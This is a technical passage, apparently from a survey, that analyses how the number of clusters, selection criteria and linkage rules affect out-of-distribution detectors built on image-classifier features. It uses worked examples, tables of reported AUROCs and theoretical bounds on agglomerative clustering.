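The k-means error $W_K$ is the sum of the squared distances from the training points to their cluster centres. Henzinger and colleagues add clusters within each class until the relative improvement falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{W_K-W_{K+1}}{W_K}<\tau .$$

The threshold $\tau$ was 0.07 for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, so an extra cluster had to reduce the error by at least 7%. Raising $\tau$ to 0.3 for traffic signs produced the coarser clusters. Like the 10% enlargement of the boxes, this was meant to make up for having too few training images per class for the boxes to converge.

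That adjustment is sensible, but it does not follow from the rule itself. The k-means error measures how tightly the clusters fit the training points, and it can keep falling until every point has its own cluster. It does not show when the clusters have become too small to represent new inputs. The user has to notice the shortage of data and change $\tau$, so the rule still requires the user to choose a number, $\tau$ instead of K.

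The meaning of $\tau$ also depends on the number of features. If a class forms a single round, bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions, splitting it in two reduces the error by a fraction $2/(\pi d)$, which is 32% with two features but only 6% with ten. With $\tau=0.07$, the rule would wrongly split the cloud when there are two features but not when there are ten.

With many features, the rule can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a class consists of two equal clusters whose means are four standard deviations apart along one of 84 features. Separating them reduces the total error by only about 5%, because most of the error comes from the other 83 features, so the rule would leave them in one box. The problem is less severe with real features, which are correlated and vary mostly along a few directions.

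The search also takes time, since k-means has to run again for every K. On the digits, clustering took 159 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds for building the boxes.

### The square-root rule

Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid the search by giving each class $\sqrt n$ clusters, where $n is the number of training images in that class. This gives 70 clusters per class on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. BBAS can leave out images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about, which lowers $n$ and therefore the number of clusters, K.

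The formula was meant to make the clusters as round as possible without using many of them. But it contains no measure of roundness, so a class of nearly identical images gets as many clusters as a very varied class of the same size.

The rule makes the number of clusters and their average size grow together. With about $\sqrt n$ images in each cluster, a new familiar input falls outside the box on a fraction $2/(\sqrt n+1)$ of its features, according to the earlier calculation for randomly drawn clusters. This is about 8.6% for a class of 500 images and 2.8% for a class of 5,000. Halving the fraction takes roughly four times as much data.

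The rule at least gives more clusters to the CIFAR dataset that benefited from them. CIFAR-10 classes get about three times as many as CIFAR-100 classes, where extra clusters slightly harmed near-OOD detection. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune K, arguing that the results for different settings were too close for an objective choice.

The total number of clusters also depends on whether the data are split by class first. For regression, which has no classes because the network predicts a number, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest treating all the training data as one set. The rule would then give 223 clusters for 50,000 images, compared with 700 if the images are first divided into ten classes.

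### Silhouette and the Bayesian information criterion

Two standard criteria from statistics choose K by looking at how the training data are arranged. The silhouette of a point compares $a$, its average distance to the other members of its cluster, with $b$, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

Silhouette values near 1 mean that the point lies well inside a separate group. The usual procedure chooses the K with the highest average silhouette. Since $b$ requires a second cluster, this procedure can never choose K = 1, the value that worked best for SSD.

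Clusters can also be well separated without fitting the data tightly. For example, two groups of points might each be spread evenly along a diagonal line, with the groups ten line-lengths apart. The average silhouette is about 0.97 with two clusters. Cutting each line in half lowers it to about 0.63 because the two halves touch, so choosing by silhouette would give two clusters rather than four. Yet four bounding boxes would cover half the area of two, leaving a box detector less empty space in which to miss unfamiliar inputs.

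The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies to probability models such as Gaussian mixtures:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=p\log n-2\log L .$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of training points, and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model accounts for the data. The best model has the lowest BIC. Unlike the k-means error, BIC penalises extra clusters, and the penalty depends heavily on the kind of covariance.

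With 512 features, a new component with its own covariance matrix adds 131,841 parameters. For 50,000 images, BIC favours adding it only if the average log-likelihood per image rises by more than 14.3. In the earlier example of two equal clusters six standard deviations apart along one feature, splitting them raises it by only about 0.46, so BIC would favour a single component despite the gap between them. If the components share a covariance matrix, the required gain drops to 0.06 and BIC favours two. The penalty does guard against fitting covariances with too little data, but BIC balances the number of parameters against the fit to the whole training distribution, while detection depends on the fit where unfamiliar inputs fall.

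### Combining many values of K

*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* avoids choosing a single K. Its detector, TAPUDD, fits Gaussian mixtures with full covariance matrices to the penultimate-layer features for K = 1 to 10, 16 and 32. For each K, it uses the mixture only to divide the training images into clusters, and then computes the usual Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance for each cluster. It combines the twelve scores in one of five ways:

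- The average gives all twelve equal weight.
- The trimmed average leaves out the most extreme scores at both ends.
- "Seesaw" checks whether most of the scores are high or low and averages the eight at that end.
- "Top" averages the eight scores that make the input look most familiar.
- "Bottom" averages the eight that make it look least familiar.

Dua and colleagues say that combining the scores ensures that an input counts as unfamiliar only if most values of K agree. The plain average can't guarantee this. If eleven scores are 130 and one is 1,000, the average is 202.5, so one value of K has raised it by more than half. Dua and colleagues introduced the trimmed average because some values of K produce such extreme scores.

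The method also needs more storage than a single mixture. The twelve mixtures contain 103 components in total. With 512 features, their means and covariances amount to about 13.6 million numbers, roughly half of what the nearest-neighbour detector stores for CIFAR-10.

Dua and colleagues found that no single value of K was best for every task and dataset. On artificial two-dimensional data, some single values missed unfamiliar points, while all five combinations of values detected them. On real images, the combinations did almost as well as the best single K. They recommend about twelve varied values of K and used the same list throughout, so the user still has to choose a list but apparently doesn't have to tune it for each task.

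Because TAPUDD doesn't need class labels, it also works for regression. Dua and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex or age from X-rays of the left hand, then made the test images darker or brighter to imitate different hospital equipment. The table shows average AUROCs for these tests and for ImageNet.

| Task | TAPUDD, average of twelve scores | Single K | Another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
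| Sex from X-rays | 81.5% | 81.5% (K = 2) | 81.3% (Mahalanobis with class labels) |
| Age from X-rays | 84.3% | 84.2% (K = 8) | 77.8% (deep ensemble) |
| ImageNet, four OOD sets | 76.3% | not reported | 90.1% (MOS) |

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different starting points, and disagreement between them suggests that an input is unfamiliar. TAPUDD's advantage over the ensemble came from moderate changes. At double the original brightness, TAPUDD reached 91.7% and the ensemble 75.8%, but both were almost perfect on extremely bright images.

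The X-ray averages are slightly too low for every method because they include the unaltered images, for which the AUROC is 50% by construction. Leaving these out raises TAPUDD's average to 83.2% for sex and 86.1% for age, but does not change how the methods rank.

On the X-rays, combining the scores barely improved on using a single K. An earlier version of the paper used K = 8 for predicting sex and got 81.7%, compared with 82.0% for the combination. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the average over six OOD sets from 93.3% to 93.6%. TAPUDD therefore helps mainly by protecting against a bad choice of K.

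The earlier version reports a much larger gain in FPR95 on the age task, from 73.2% with K = 8 to 42.3% with the combination, but these figures conflict with its AUROCs. For the brightest images, it reports an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 54.1% for the K = 8 detector. A detector with an FPR95 of 54.1% can't have an AUROC above 97.3%, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

### Is the expected order a good defence?

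On ImageNet, TAPUDD did far worse on average than MOS, a method that adds an "others" category to groups of classes and flags an input if "others" gets a high probability in every group. Dua and colleagues argue that the average is misleading. They consider Textures more unfamiliar than the other three OOD sets, so they expect a reliable detector to do better on it than on the others. Only TAPUDD and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector showed this pattern.

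| OOD set | TAPUDD | Mahalanobis | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 70.00% | 59.60% | 98.15% |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.47% | 67.96% | 92.01% |
| Places (scenes) | 66.97% | 66.48% | 89.05% |
| Textures | 97.59% | 74.96% | 81.27% |

This defence doesn't work, because a perfect detector would score 100% on all four sets and so wouldn't put Textures first. All four sets count as unfamiliar in this test, so MOS is right to detect nearly all the iNaturalist images. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist is 9.2%, compared with 84.5% for TAPUDD.

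The evidence for the expected order is also partly circular. Dua and colleagues point out that Textures looks least like ImageNet to a person, and that most of its images lie away from the dense ImageNet regions in a plot of penultimate-layer features. But TAPUDD measures distance in those same features, so the plot can help explain why TAPUDD ranks Textures first, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. The X-ray test is less circular because the researchers set the size of each brightness change themselves. TAPUDD's result on Textures is still impressive, at more than ten points above the next-best method.

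### Judging K by accuracy on familiar data

Garg and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, propose choosing the clustering by how well a classifier can learn it. They train a network without labels, divide its features with k-means, and train a classifier to predict each image's cluster, which serves as a made-up class, or pseudo-label. They argue that a classifier that predicts these pseudo-labels well on held-out familiar images has learned a consistent rule, which unfamiliar inputs will tend not to follow.

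In Garg and Wang's method, K changes what the network learns, whereas a post-hoc detector uses K only to summarize the fixed features of a finished network. Their OOD score also depends on how strongly a chosen layer responds to the input, not on distances to clusters. A value of K that is good for training may therefore be a poor choice for bounding boxes or covariances.

The first evidence comes from a small experiment with digits as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. A classifier trained on random labels had 10.7% test accuracy and an AUROC of 84.3%. With labels from clustering the raw images, the figures were 94.2% and 93.2%, and with the true labels they were 99.5% and 97.4%. Accuracy and detection rose together, but the experiment compared only three classifiers, and one of them had labels that were impossible to learn.

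They then compared four ways of training the initial network without labels. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method with the most accurate nearest-neighbour classification also gave the best detection. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is therefore useful for choosing features, but it is normally measured against the true classes, so using it probably requires labels that the method is supposed to do without.

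The results of the experiment on K itself are more complicated. The accuracy gap in the table is accuracy on training images minus accuracy on test images, in percentage points.

| K over all the data | CIFAR-10: test accuracy / gap | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: test accuracy / gap | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.7% / 3.1 | 94.62% | – | – |
| 10 | 95.1% / 3.4 | 94.01% | 88.7% / 5.3 | 74.50% |
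| 20 | 93.8% / 2.9 | 95.40% | 87.1% / 5.6 | 76.28% |
| 50 | 89.3% / 4.7 | 90.08% | 85.4% / 5.1 | 79.26% |
| 100 | 86.7% / 4.3 | 87.96% | 84.6% / 4.3 | 85.71% |
| 200 | 80.7% / 8.4 | 79.02% | 79.0% / 4.5 | 86.21% |
| 500 | – | – | 53.2% / 5.5 | 78.59% |

Test accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing K. On CIFAR-100, choosing by test accuracy would give K = 10, which has the worst AUROC in the column. A classifier with fewer classes to tell apart has an easier task, so its accuracy tends to be higher even if it has learned less about the images.

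The accuracy gap is a better guide to choosing K than test accuracy. It selects K = 20 on CIFAR-10, the best value, and K = 100 on CIFAR-100, which scores half a point below the best. Its rank correlation with AUROC is also higher, where 1 means two orderings agree completely and −1 means one reverses the other. The correlation between a small gap and a high AUROC is 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100. The correlation between high test accuracy and a high AUROC is 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and −0.66 on CIFAR-100.

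But the gap has a similar weakness for very small K. With a single pseudo-label, every prediction is correct and the gap is zero, so the rule would select a classifier that has learned nothing. The user has to exclude such values beforehand. Garg and Wang say that the gap can't identify the best K on its own, and they don't follow it strictly. In their comparison of training methods, the CIFAR-100 results match those for K = 200, although K = 100 has the smallest gap.

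Garg and Wang also combined classifiers trained with 5, 10 and 20 pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. For each channel, they took the weakest response among the three networks, which raised the AUROC from 95.40% for the best single network to 96.35%. Combining three networks trained on the true labels gained only 0.50 points. However, they chose 5, 10 and 20 because these values gave similar detection performance, so the selection used OOD results.

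The number of clusters can matter much less when the network starts from good features. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on pseudo-labels from the clustering method SCAN. The familiar data were photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar data were pictures of birds. The AUROC was 99.1% with 10 clusters, 98.3% with 20 and 98.9% with 30, compared with 93.8% without fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues recommend using the true number of classes if it is known, although in this test 30 clusters did no better than 10.

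The quality of the clusters made a bigger difference. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, fine-tuning on SCAN's pseudo-labels raised the AUROC from 86.5% to 93.3%, while k-means pseudo-labels raised it only to 87.3%. Cohen and colleagues warn that images assigned to the wrong cluster distort that cluster's covariance, and use nearest-neighbour rather than Mahalanobis distances for their main results.

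### Simulating unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to make substitute OOD examples from the familiar data and tune the detector on those. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for a logit-based detector whose main setting is a number N. The value chosen with synthetic examples was close to the one chosen with several real OOD sets, and detection was about as good. This is encouraging, but N is unrelated to clusters, and the best K may depend more than N does on where the unfamiliar inputs fall in feature space.

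*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) leaves out some of the training categories, trains a network on the rest, and treats the missing categories as unfamiliar. It then uses the detector settings that work best in this simulation to build a detector for the original network. The same procedure could select K by directly measuring how well each value detects the missing categories.

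Leaving out categories requires extra training and a choice of how many to leave out. If too few are left out, the sample of unfamiliar inputs is narrow, but leaving out too many produces a network that differs too much from the original. In the paper, this number is chosen by drawing new simulated datasets and checking which settings still work.

Held-out classes from the same dataset are also likely to resemble near-OOD inputs more than far-OOD ones. A K tuned to detect a held-out CIFAR-100 class might therefore be wrong for images of house numbers or textures.

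## What does the linkage rule change?

In agglomerative clustering, the method BBAS uses, the linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters. Once the number of clusters, K, is chosen, which training images are grouped together depends on this rule. The rule makes no difference when all the images share one cluster or each image has its own. For any K between these extremes, two rules can divide the same images very differently, so a box detector may accept an input under one rule and reject it under the other.

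### Four definitions of distance

Agglomerative clustering builds its clusters from the bottom up:

1. Put each of the $n$ points in its own cluster.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of clusters.
3. Merge the two closest clusters.
4. Compute the distance from the merged cluster to each of the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until K clusters remain.

Merging until one cluster remains takes $n-1$ merges and gives a clustering for every K from $n$ down to 1. A single run therefore covers every K, whereas k-means needs a separate run for each.

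The four common linkage rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_{\text{single}}(A,B)&=\min_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b),\\
d_{\text{complete}}(A,B)&=\max_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b),\\
d_{\text{average}}(A,B)&=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} d(a,b),\\
d_{\text{Ward}}(A,B)&=\frac{|A||B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Single linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest pair of points, one from each cluster, and complete linkage uses the furthest pair. Average linkage takes the mean distance over all such pairs. Ward's method uses the amount by which merging the two clusters would raise the k-means error, so it is similar to k-means but works from the bottom up.

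Step 4 doesn't require going back to the individual points. Lance and Williams showed in the 1960s that one formula can update the distances for many rules:

$$d(A\cup B,C)=\alpha_A d(A,C)+\alpha_B d(B,C)+\beta\, d(A,B)+\gamma\,|d(A,C)-d(B,C)| .$$

*Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) lists the coefficients and reports that the formula now covers about 20 methods. Single and complete linkage both use ½ for each $\alpha$ and zero for $\beta$. They differ only in the sign of $\gamma$, which is −½ for single linkage and +½ for complete linkage. If $A$ is 3 units from $C$ and $B$ is 5, the cluster formed by merging $A$ and $B$ is 4 − 1 = 3 units from $C$ under single linkage and 4 + 1 = 5 under complete linkage. Average linkage sets $\gamma$ to zero and weights the two distances by cluster size, which gives 4 if $A$ and $B$ are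 equally large.

Ward's method needs more care in practice because two programs described as using it can produce different clusters. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) reports subtle but important differences between the programs that offer it, including in the form of the distances they take as input.

### Seven points on a diagonal

Suppose the training features are seven points $(t,t)$, with $t$ equal to 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6, 8 and 8.5. The distance between two points is $\sqrt2$ times the difference between their $t$ values, so those differences determine the order of the merges.

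Single linkage first joins 8 and 8.5, which differ by 0.5, and then 0 and 1. The point 2.1 is 1.1 from the nearest member of {0, 1}, so it joins that cluster. The point 3.3 is 1.2 from 2.1 and joins as well, which leaves three clusters.

Complete linkage makes the same first two merges. After that, the point at 2.1 is 2.1 away from {0, 1}, because complete linkage measures the distance to the furthest member. It is closer to 3.3, so those two points merge, and 4.6 joins them in the last step.

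| Linkage rule | Three clusters, by value of $t$ | Total area of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Single | {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3}, {4.6}, {8, 8.5} | 11.14 |
| Complete | {0, 1}, {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, {8, 8.5} | 7.5 |

Average linkage and Ward's method give the same clusters as complete linkage here.

A new input at (3.0, 0.3) lies well away from the diagonal. Both of its features are between 0 and 3.3, so it falls inside the large single-linkage box, and a box detector accepts it. But it lies outside every complete-linkage box, because its first feature is outside the box from 0 to 1 and its second is outside the box from 2.1 to 4.6.

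The complete-linkage boxes have a smaller area but cover slightly more of the diagonal, where the familiar inputs lie. They cover a total length of 4.0 in $t$, compared with 3.8 for single linkage. The two rules also leave different gaps. An input at (3.9, 3.9) falls outside all the single-linkage boxes, and one at (1.5, 1.5) falls outside all the complete-linkage boxes.

Single linkage produced the large box by chaining, or adding one nearby point after another no matter how far apart the ends of the cluster become. It can join a hundred points spaced one unit apart in a line into a cluster 99 units long without making any merge at a distance above one. In image features, a chain of slightly different photographs could connect two that have little in common.

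A box can fit a long cluster well if the cluster is stretched along a single feature, because the box can then be long in that direction and narrow in all the others. Empty space appears when the cluster bends, or when it is tilted so that several features change together. Yahiaoui and colleagues conclude that roughly spherical clusters suit boxes best. Compact clusters do keep the boxes small, but when there are many features, a ball fills little of its box (only 0.25% of the volume with ten features).

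### What can theory guarantee?

Complete linkage controls the diameter of a cluster, which is the largest distance between any two of its members. Dasgupta and Laber (2024) show in *New bounds on the cohesion of complete-link and other linkage methods* that each merge joins the two clusters whose union has the smallest diameter, and that this diameter never falls from one merge to the next. So if the last merge creates a cluster with a diameter of 5, no other cluster can have a diameter greater than 5.

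However, complete linkage is greedy. It takes the best merge available at each step and can't undo an earlier one, so its widest cluster may be wider than necessary. Dasgupta and Laber compare that cluster's width with the smallest maximum width that any division into K clusters could achieve. They show that the ratio is at most $2K-2$ for K up to 4 and at most about $K^{1.30}$ for larger K.

With two clusters, the widest cluster is at most twice as wide as it has to be. With 22 clusters, the number BBAS uses for each CIFAR-100 class, the bound rises to about 56 times, and with 70 to about 250 times. Dasgupta and Laber acknowledge that bounds this high aren't informative for practical applications.

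Complete linkage's theoretical advantage over single linkage also depends on which optimum is used for comparison. The worst-case ratio of the largest cluster diameter to the smallest possible maximum diameter grows at least in proportion to K under both rules, so it doesn't show that complete linkage is better. Dasgupta and Laber distinguish the rules by comparing the largest diameter with the smallest possible average diameter. Under complete linkage, the largest diameter is always within a factor of about $K^{1.59}$ of that average, while under single linkage it exceeds the average on some datasets by a factor that grows as $K^2$.

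In *Analysis of Agglomerative Clustering*, Ackermann, Blömer and colleagues (2010) proved a much stronger result for complete linkage, with a factor that grows only as the logarithm of K. But their proof treats the number of dimensions as a constant, so the result is of little use for feature vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries.

Laber and Batista (2024) prove in *On the cohesion and separability of average-link for hierarchical agglomerative clustering* that, under average linkage, the average distance between members of the same cluster never exceeds the average distance between any two clusters. Single and complete linkage can violate this bound. In the worst cases, the ratio of the first average to the second grows in proportion to $n$ for single linkage and to $\sqrt n$ for complete linkage.

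*Analysis of Ward's Method* (Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt, 2019) shows that the method's k-means error is at most twice the minimum if the best clusters are well separated. If those clusters also satisfy a condition on their balance, Ward's method finds them exactly.

Worst cases may be rare, so Laber and Batista also compared the first three rules on ten real datasets, using Euclidean distance. One group of tests used values of K within four of $\sqrt n$, the formula BBAS applies within each class. In the table, a score of 1 means a rule gave the best of the three results every time, and lower scores are worse.

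| Property of the clusters, K near $\sqrt n$ | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest diameter | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Largest average distance within a cluster | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Smallest average distance between two clusters | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The widest single-linkage cluster was typically about twice as wide as the widest complete-linkage one. With more clusters (between $n/10$ and $n/2$), the single-linkage score fell further, to 0.38. Laber and Batista recommend average linkage when both compactness and separation matter. Compactness is probably more important for bounding boxes, because a box detector doesn't need its clusters to be far apart.

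Even so, limiting a cluster's diameter only indirectly keeps its boxes small. BBAS measures Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two images' activation fractions. With 1,024 fractions, an average difference of 0.05 gives a distance of about 51, but no single fraction can differ by more than 1. Limiting the diameter to 51 therefore doesn't limit any one side of the box. The minima, maxima and penultimate-layer features are even less constrained, because BBAS includes them in the boxes but doesn't use them for clustering.

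If the distance between two images were the largest difference in any one feature, a cluster's diameter would be the longest side of its box. But one unusual feature could then keep two otherwise similar images apart.

### The cost of storing every distance

The usual implementation keeps a table of distances and updates it after every merge. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) calls this the "stored dissimilarities approach". For $n$ points, the table has $n(n-1)/2$ entries, so its size grows with the square of $n$. *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* describes this growth as a difficulty in clustering large numbers of genes.

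| Images clustered together | Pairwise distances | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one CIFAR-100 class) | 125,000 | 1 MB |
| 5,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 12.5 million | 100 MB |
| 50,000 (all of CIFAR-10) | 1.25 billion | 10 GB |
| 1.2 million (all of ImageNet-1K) | 720 billion | 5.8 TB |

Clustering within classes takes much less memory and time. Dividing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into ten equal classes cuts the table of distances to a hundredth of its size, as long as the program handles one class at a time. The ten tables together contain a tenth as many distances, so the computation is also faster. This helps explain why BBAS can cluster CIFAR-100 in seconds.

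A detector without class labels has to cluster all the training data at once. K-means is much easier to run at that scale because it compares each image with K centres instead of with every other image.

Ward's method can also save memory. It needs only the centre and size of each cluster, so a program can recompute distances as needed instead of storing them all. Complete linkage uses the distance between the furthest pair of points in two clusters, which can't be computed from the clusters' centres and sizes.

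### Linkage and K in the BBAS experiments

In 2021, Wu and colleagues called the choice of clustering algorithm for box monitors an open question and used k-means without comparing it with other algorithms. Yahiaoui and colleagues later compared k-means with single, complete and average linkage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the number of clusters per class and kept the rest of BBAS the same.

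| Clustering method | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single linkage | hardly changes with K in any test |
| Complete linkage | rises with K on CIFAR-10, for near-OOD and far-OOD images; falls slightly on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 |
| Average linkage | usually between single and complete linkage |
| k-means | below complete linkage |

Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of clusters, K, and plotted AUROC against it for each linkage rule. Complete linkage consistently did best on the far-OOD sets, while near-OOD results depended less on the linkage rule.

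Agglomerative clusters are nested, which helps explain these results. Going from K to K + 1 clusters splits one cluster in two and leaves the rest unchanged. The two new boxes lie inside the old one, so any input outside the old box on some feature is also outside both new boxes on that feature. An input's exceedance count can therefore never fall as K grows. This is true of familiar inputs too, so AUROC improves only if the scores of some unfamiliar inputs rise past those of familiar ones. With k-means, the count can fall, because changing K can redraw every cluster.

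On CIFAR-10, complete linkage apparently raised the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar images. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, where the clusters are smaller and the box limits noisier, it probably raised the scores of familiar images slightly more.

Yahiaoui and colleagues explain the flat results for single linkage by saying that its clusters are long and connected, so adding more of them doesn't shrink the total volume of the boxes much. Another likely cause is that single linkage tends to leave most points in one large cluster and split off isolated points. In an extreme case, dividing 500 images into 22 clusters would produce one cluster of 479 images and 21 clusters of one image each.

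The large box would then hardly change. A box over the default 3,584 features has 7,168 limits, so each of the 500 images sets about 14 of them on average. If the 21 isolated images set an average number of limits, removing them changes only about 4% of the total. They probably set more than average, but most of the box would stay the same. The 21 single-image boxes add little, because a new input would almost never match one of them exactly.

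If this is right, the single-linkage curve shows roughly how well BBAS works with one box per class. All the linkage rules give the same result at K = 1, so the gap between the single-linkage and complete-linkage curves mostly measures the benefit of splitting a class into useful pieces. Single linkage may also be safer when a class has few images, because it would make little use of the extra clusters.

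The poor result for k-means is harder to interpret. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute it to Euclidean distances, which become less informative when there are many features. But Manhattan distances also tend to become more alike as the number of features grows, and the comparison changes both the distance and the clustering method. The reason may instead be that k-means minimises the total squared distance to the centres, so it can leave one distant image in a large cluster without adding much to that total. That image could widen the box on many features. Running complete linkage with Euclidean distance would help to separate the two explanations.

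Despite these differences, Yahiaoui and colleagues say that BBAS's parameters have "a minimal impact on the overall performance". The linkage results can fit that statement if the differences are consistent but small. But the statement is too strong for the parameters as a whole, because the choice of features in the boxes alone changed AUROC on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 by more than seven points. Their weaker claim, that even suboptimal settings give useful results, is better supported.

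The sweep also covers only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one type of network. ImageNet classes fall between the two in size, so these results don't show whether extra complete-linkage clusters would help there.

### Why the choice barely mattered for the KAN detector

Canevaro and colleagues found almost no difference between clustering methods for their KAN detector, which trains a separate network on each cluster. They tried six methods on CIFAR-10:

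| Clustering method | How it forms clusters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | assigns points to the nearest centre | 94.12 ± 0.59% |
| Agglomerative | merges the closest clusters | 94.12 ± 0.59% |
| BIRCH | compresses the data into a tree of small groups, then clusters those | 94.12 ± 0.59% |
| Spectral | divides a graph that connects similar points | 94.11 ± 0.59% |
| Bisecting k-means | repeatedly splits a cluster in two | 94.10 ± 0.57% |
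| DBSCAN | joins points in dense regions | 89.82 ± 4.64% |

The first three methods have the same average and the same spread between runs, to two decimal places, so they probably divided the images in nearly the same way. The detector uses ten clusters for CIFAR-10, and a trained classifier already separates the ten classes fairly well, so all the methods may have grouped the images by class.

Theory supports this interpretation. Laber and Batista prove that average linkage finds the best clustering if that clustering's widest cluster has a diameter less than a third of the smallest average distance between two clusters. Under that condition, every distance within a cluster is smaller than every distance between clusters, so single and complete linkage find the same groups. Real image features are unlikely to be separated this well, but the linkage rule matters less as they approach this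 condition.

Clustering is much harder in BBAS. The class labels already separate the classes, and the linkage rule then divides each CIFAR-10 class into about 70 clusters. There may be no natural gaps within a class, so different rules are more likely to produce different clusters. The KAN result therefore doesn't contradict the BBAS sweep.

The comparison with k-means is also weak evidence about the linkage rule. Canevaro and colleagues tested only one agglomerative method and didn't name its linkage rule when describing the test. The work they cite for it is about Ward's method, which minimises the same error as k-means, so if they used Ward's method, the two should agree closely.

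DBSCAN was the exception, with an AUROC about four points lower. It is a density-based method that takes a radius, $\varepsilon$, and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius counts as dense, and DBSCAN joins dense points that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other into a cluster. Points that are not within $\varepsilon$ of any dense point stay unassigned.

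If a single neighbour is enough to make a point dense, DBSCAN produces the same groups as single linkage stopped at distance $\varepsilon$, except that it leaves isolated points unassigned. In the seven-point example, a radius of 1.25, measured in $t$, gives the clusters {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {8, 8.5} and leaves 4.6 unassigned. DBSCAN can form chains too, although requiring more neighbours makes it harder for a few stray points to connect two groups.

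Canevaro and colleagues put all the unassigned images into one extra cluster, which they blame for the lower AUROC. These images can come from distant parts of the feature space, so a KAN trained on them may learn to treat a wide range of values as familiar. The results varied by 4.64 points between runs, more than the average drop, so the unassigned images may have lowered the AUROC much more in some runs than in others.

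The same approach could fail badly for a box detector, because two leftover images at opposite corners of the feature space would produce a box that covers almost everything. Discarding the leftover images would avoid this, but the detector would then flag more of the unusual inputs that belong to the training distribution.

### Does the cluster summary change the answer?

A linkage rule can affect detection only through the summary the detector computes for each cluster. In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua and colleagues argue that agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN are "less compatible with Mahalanobis distance" than a Gaussian mixture and require careful tuning. For agglomerative clustering, the setting to tune is the linkage rule. Dua and colleagues don't test this claim, since their experiment compares a mixture only with k-means, on artificial data with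 two features. They report that k-means missed unfamiliar points near the clusters.

Part of that experiment is puzzling. One of the datasets in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* has two tilted clusters with means nine units apart and a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. With K = 2, k-means should find almost exactly the same two groups as a mixture model. If the detector then computed each group's covariance from its members, the Mahalanobis scores would also be almost identical. Any large difference between the two methods on this dataset must therefore come from a different K or from how the covariances were estimated.

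Chaining can do less harm with Mahalanobis distance than with boxes. In the example with seven points and an unfamiliar input at (3.0, 0.3), suppose each cluster also has a variance of 0.04 across the diagonal, so that covariances can have an inverse. The single-linkage cluster {4.6} still has no variance along the diagonal, so its covariance has no inverse. The Mahalanobis detector therefore has to leave that cluster out and score its point against the other clusters.

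| Cluster summary | Single linkage: unfamiliar input / highest training score | Complete linkage: unfamiliar input / highest training score |
|---|---|---|
| Box, exceedance distance | 0 / 0 | 1.8 / 0 |
| Mean, Euclidean distance | 1.91 / 2.26 | 2.51 / 1.79 |
| Mean and separate covariance, squared Mahalanobis distance | 91.1 / 5.9 | 93.8 / 1.5 |

With boxes or Euclidean distance, the detector can separate the unfamiliar input from the training points only under complete linkage. With Mahalanobis distance, it gives the unfamiliar input a far higher score than any training point under both linkage rules. Unlike a box or a mean, the covariance reflects how narrow the long cluster is across the diagonal.

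This works because the chain is straight. A covariance describes a stretched ellipse, so if the chain bends, the ellipse again includes empty space. In the L-shaped data that Canevaro and colleagues used, for example, the two arms touch, so single linkage would tend to keep them together, and one ellipse around both would extend into the missing corner.

The stronger reason to doubt agglomerative clusters with separate covariances is that some may have far too few members for their covariance matrix to have an inverse, since no linkage rule guarantees a minimum cluster size. K-means and Gaussian mixtures can have the same problem.

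With a shared covariance, cluster size would matter much less, but the linkage rule would still determine where the means are and how much variation counts as within-cluster. No study appears to have compared all four linkage rules across boxes, means, and separate and shared covariances on the same features. The BBAS sweep, the most direct evidence so far, leaves out Ward's method and tests the other three rules only with boxes.

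## Which layers should be monitored?

A detector can only detect differences that appear in the features it uses. On CIFAR networks, BBAS uses the penultimate layer and the last two convolutional layers, while SSD uses the end of the last block. With SSD, extra clusters helped or harmed detection depending on the block.

### What early and late layers respond to

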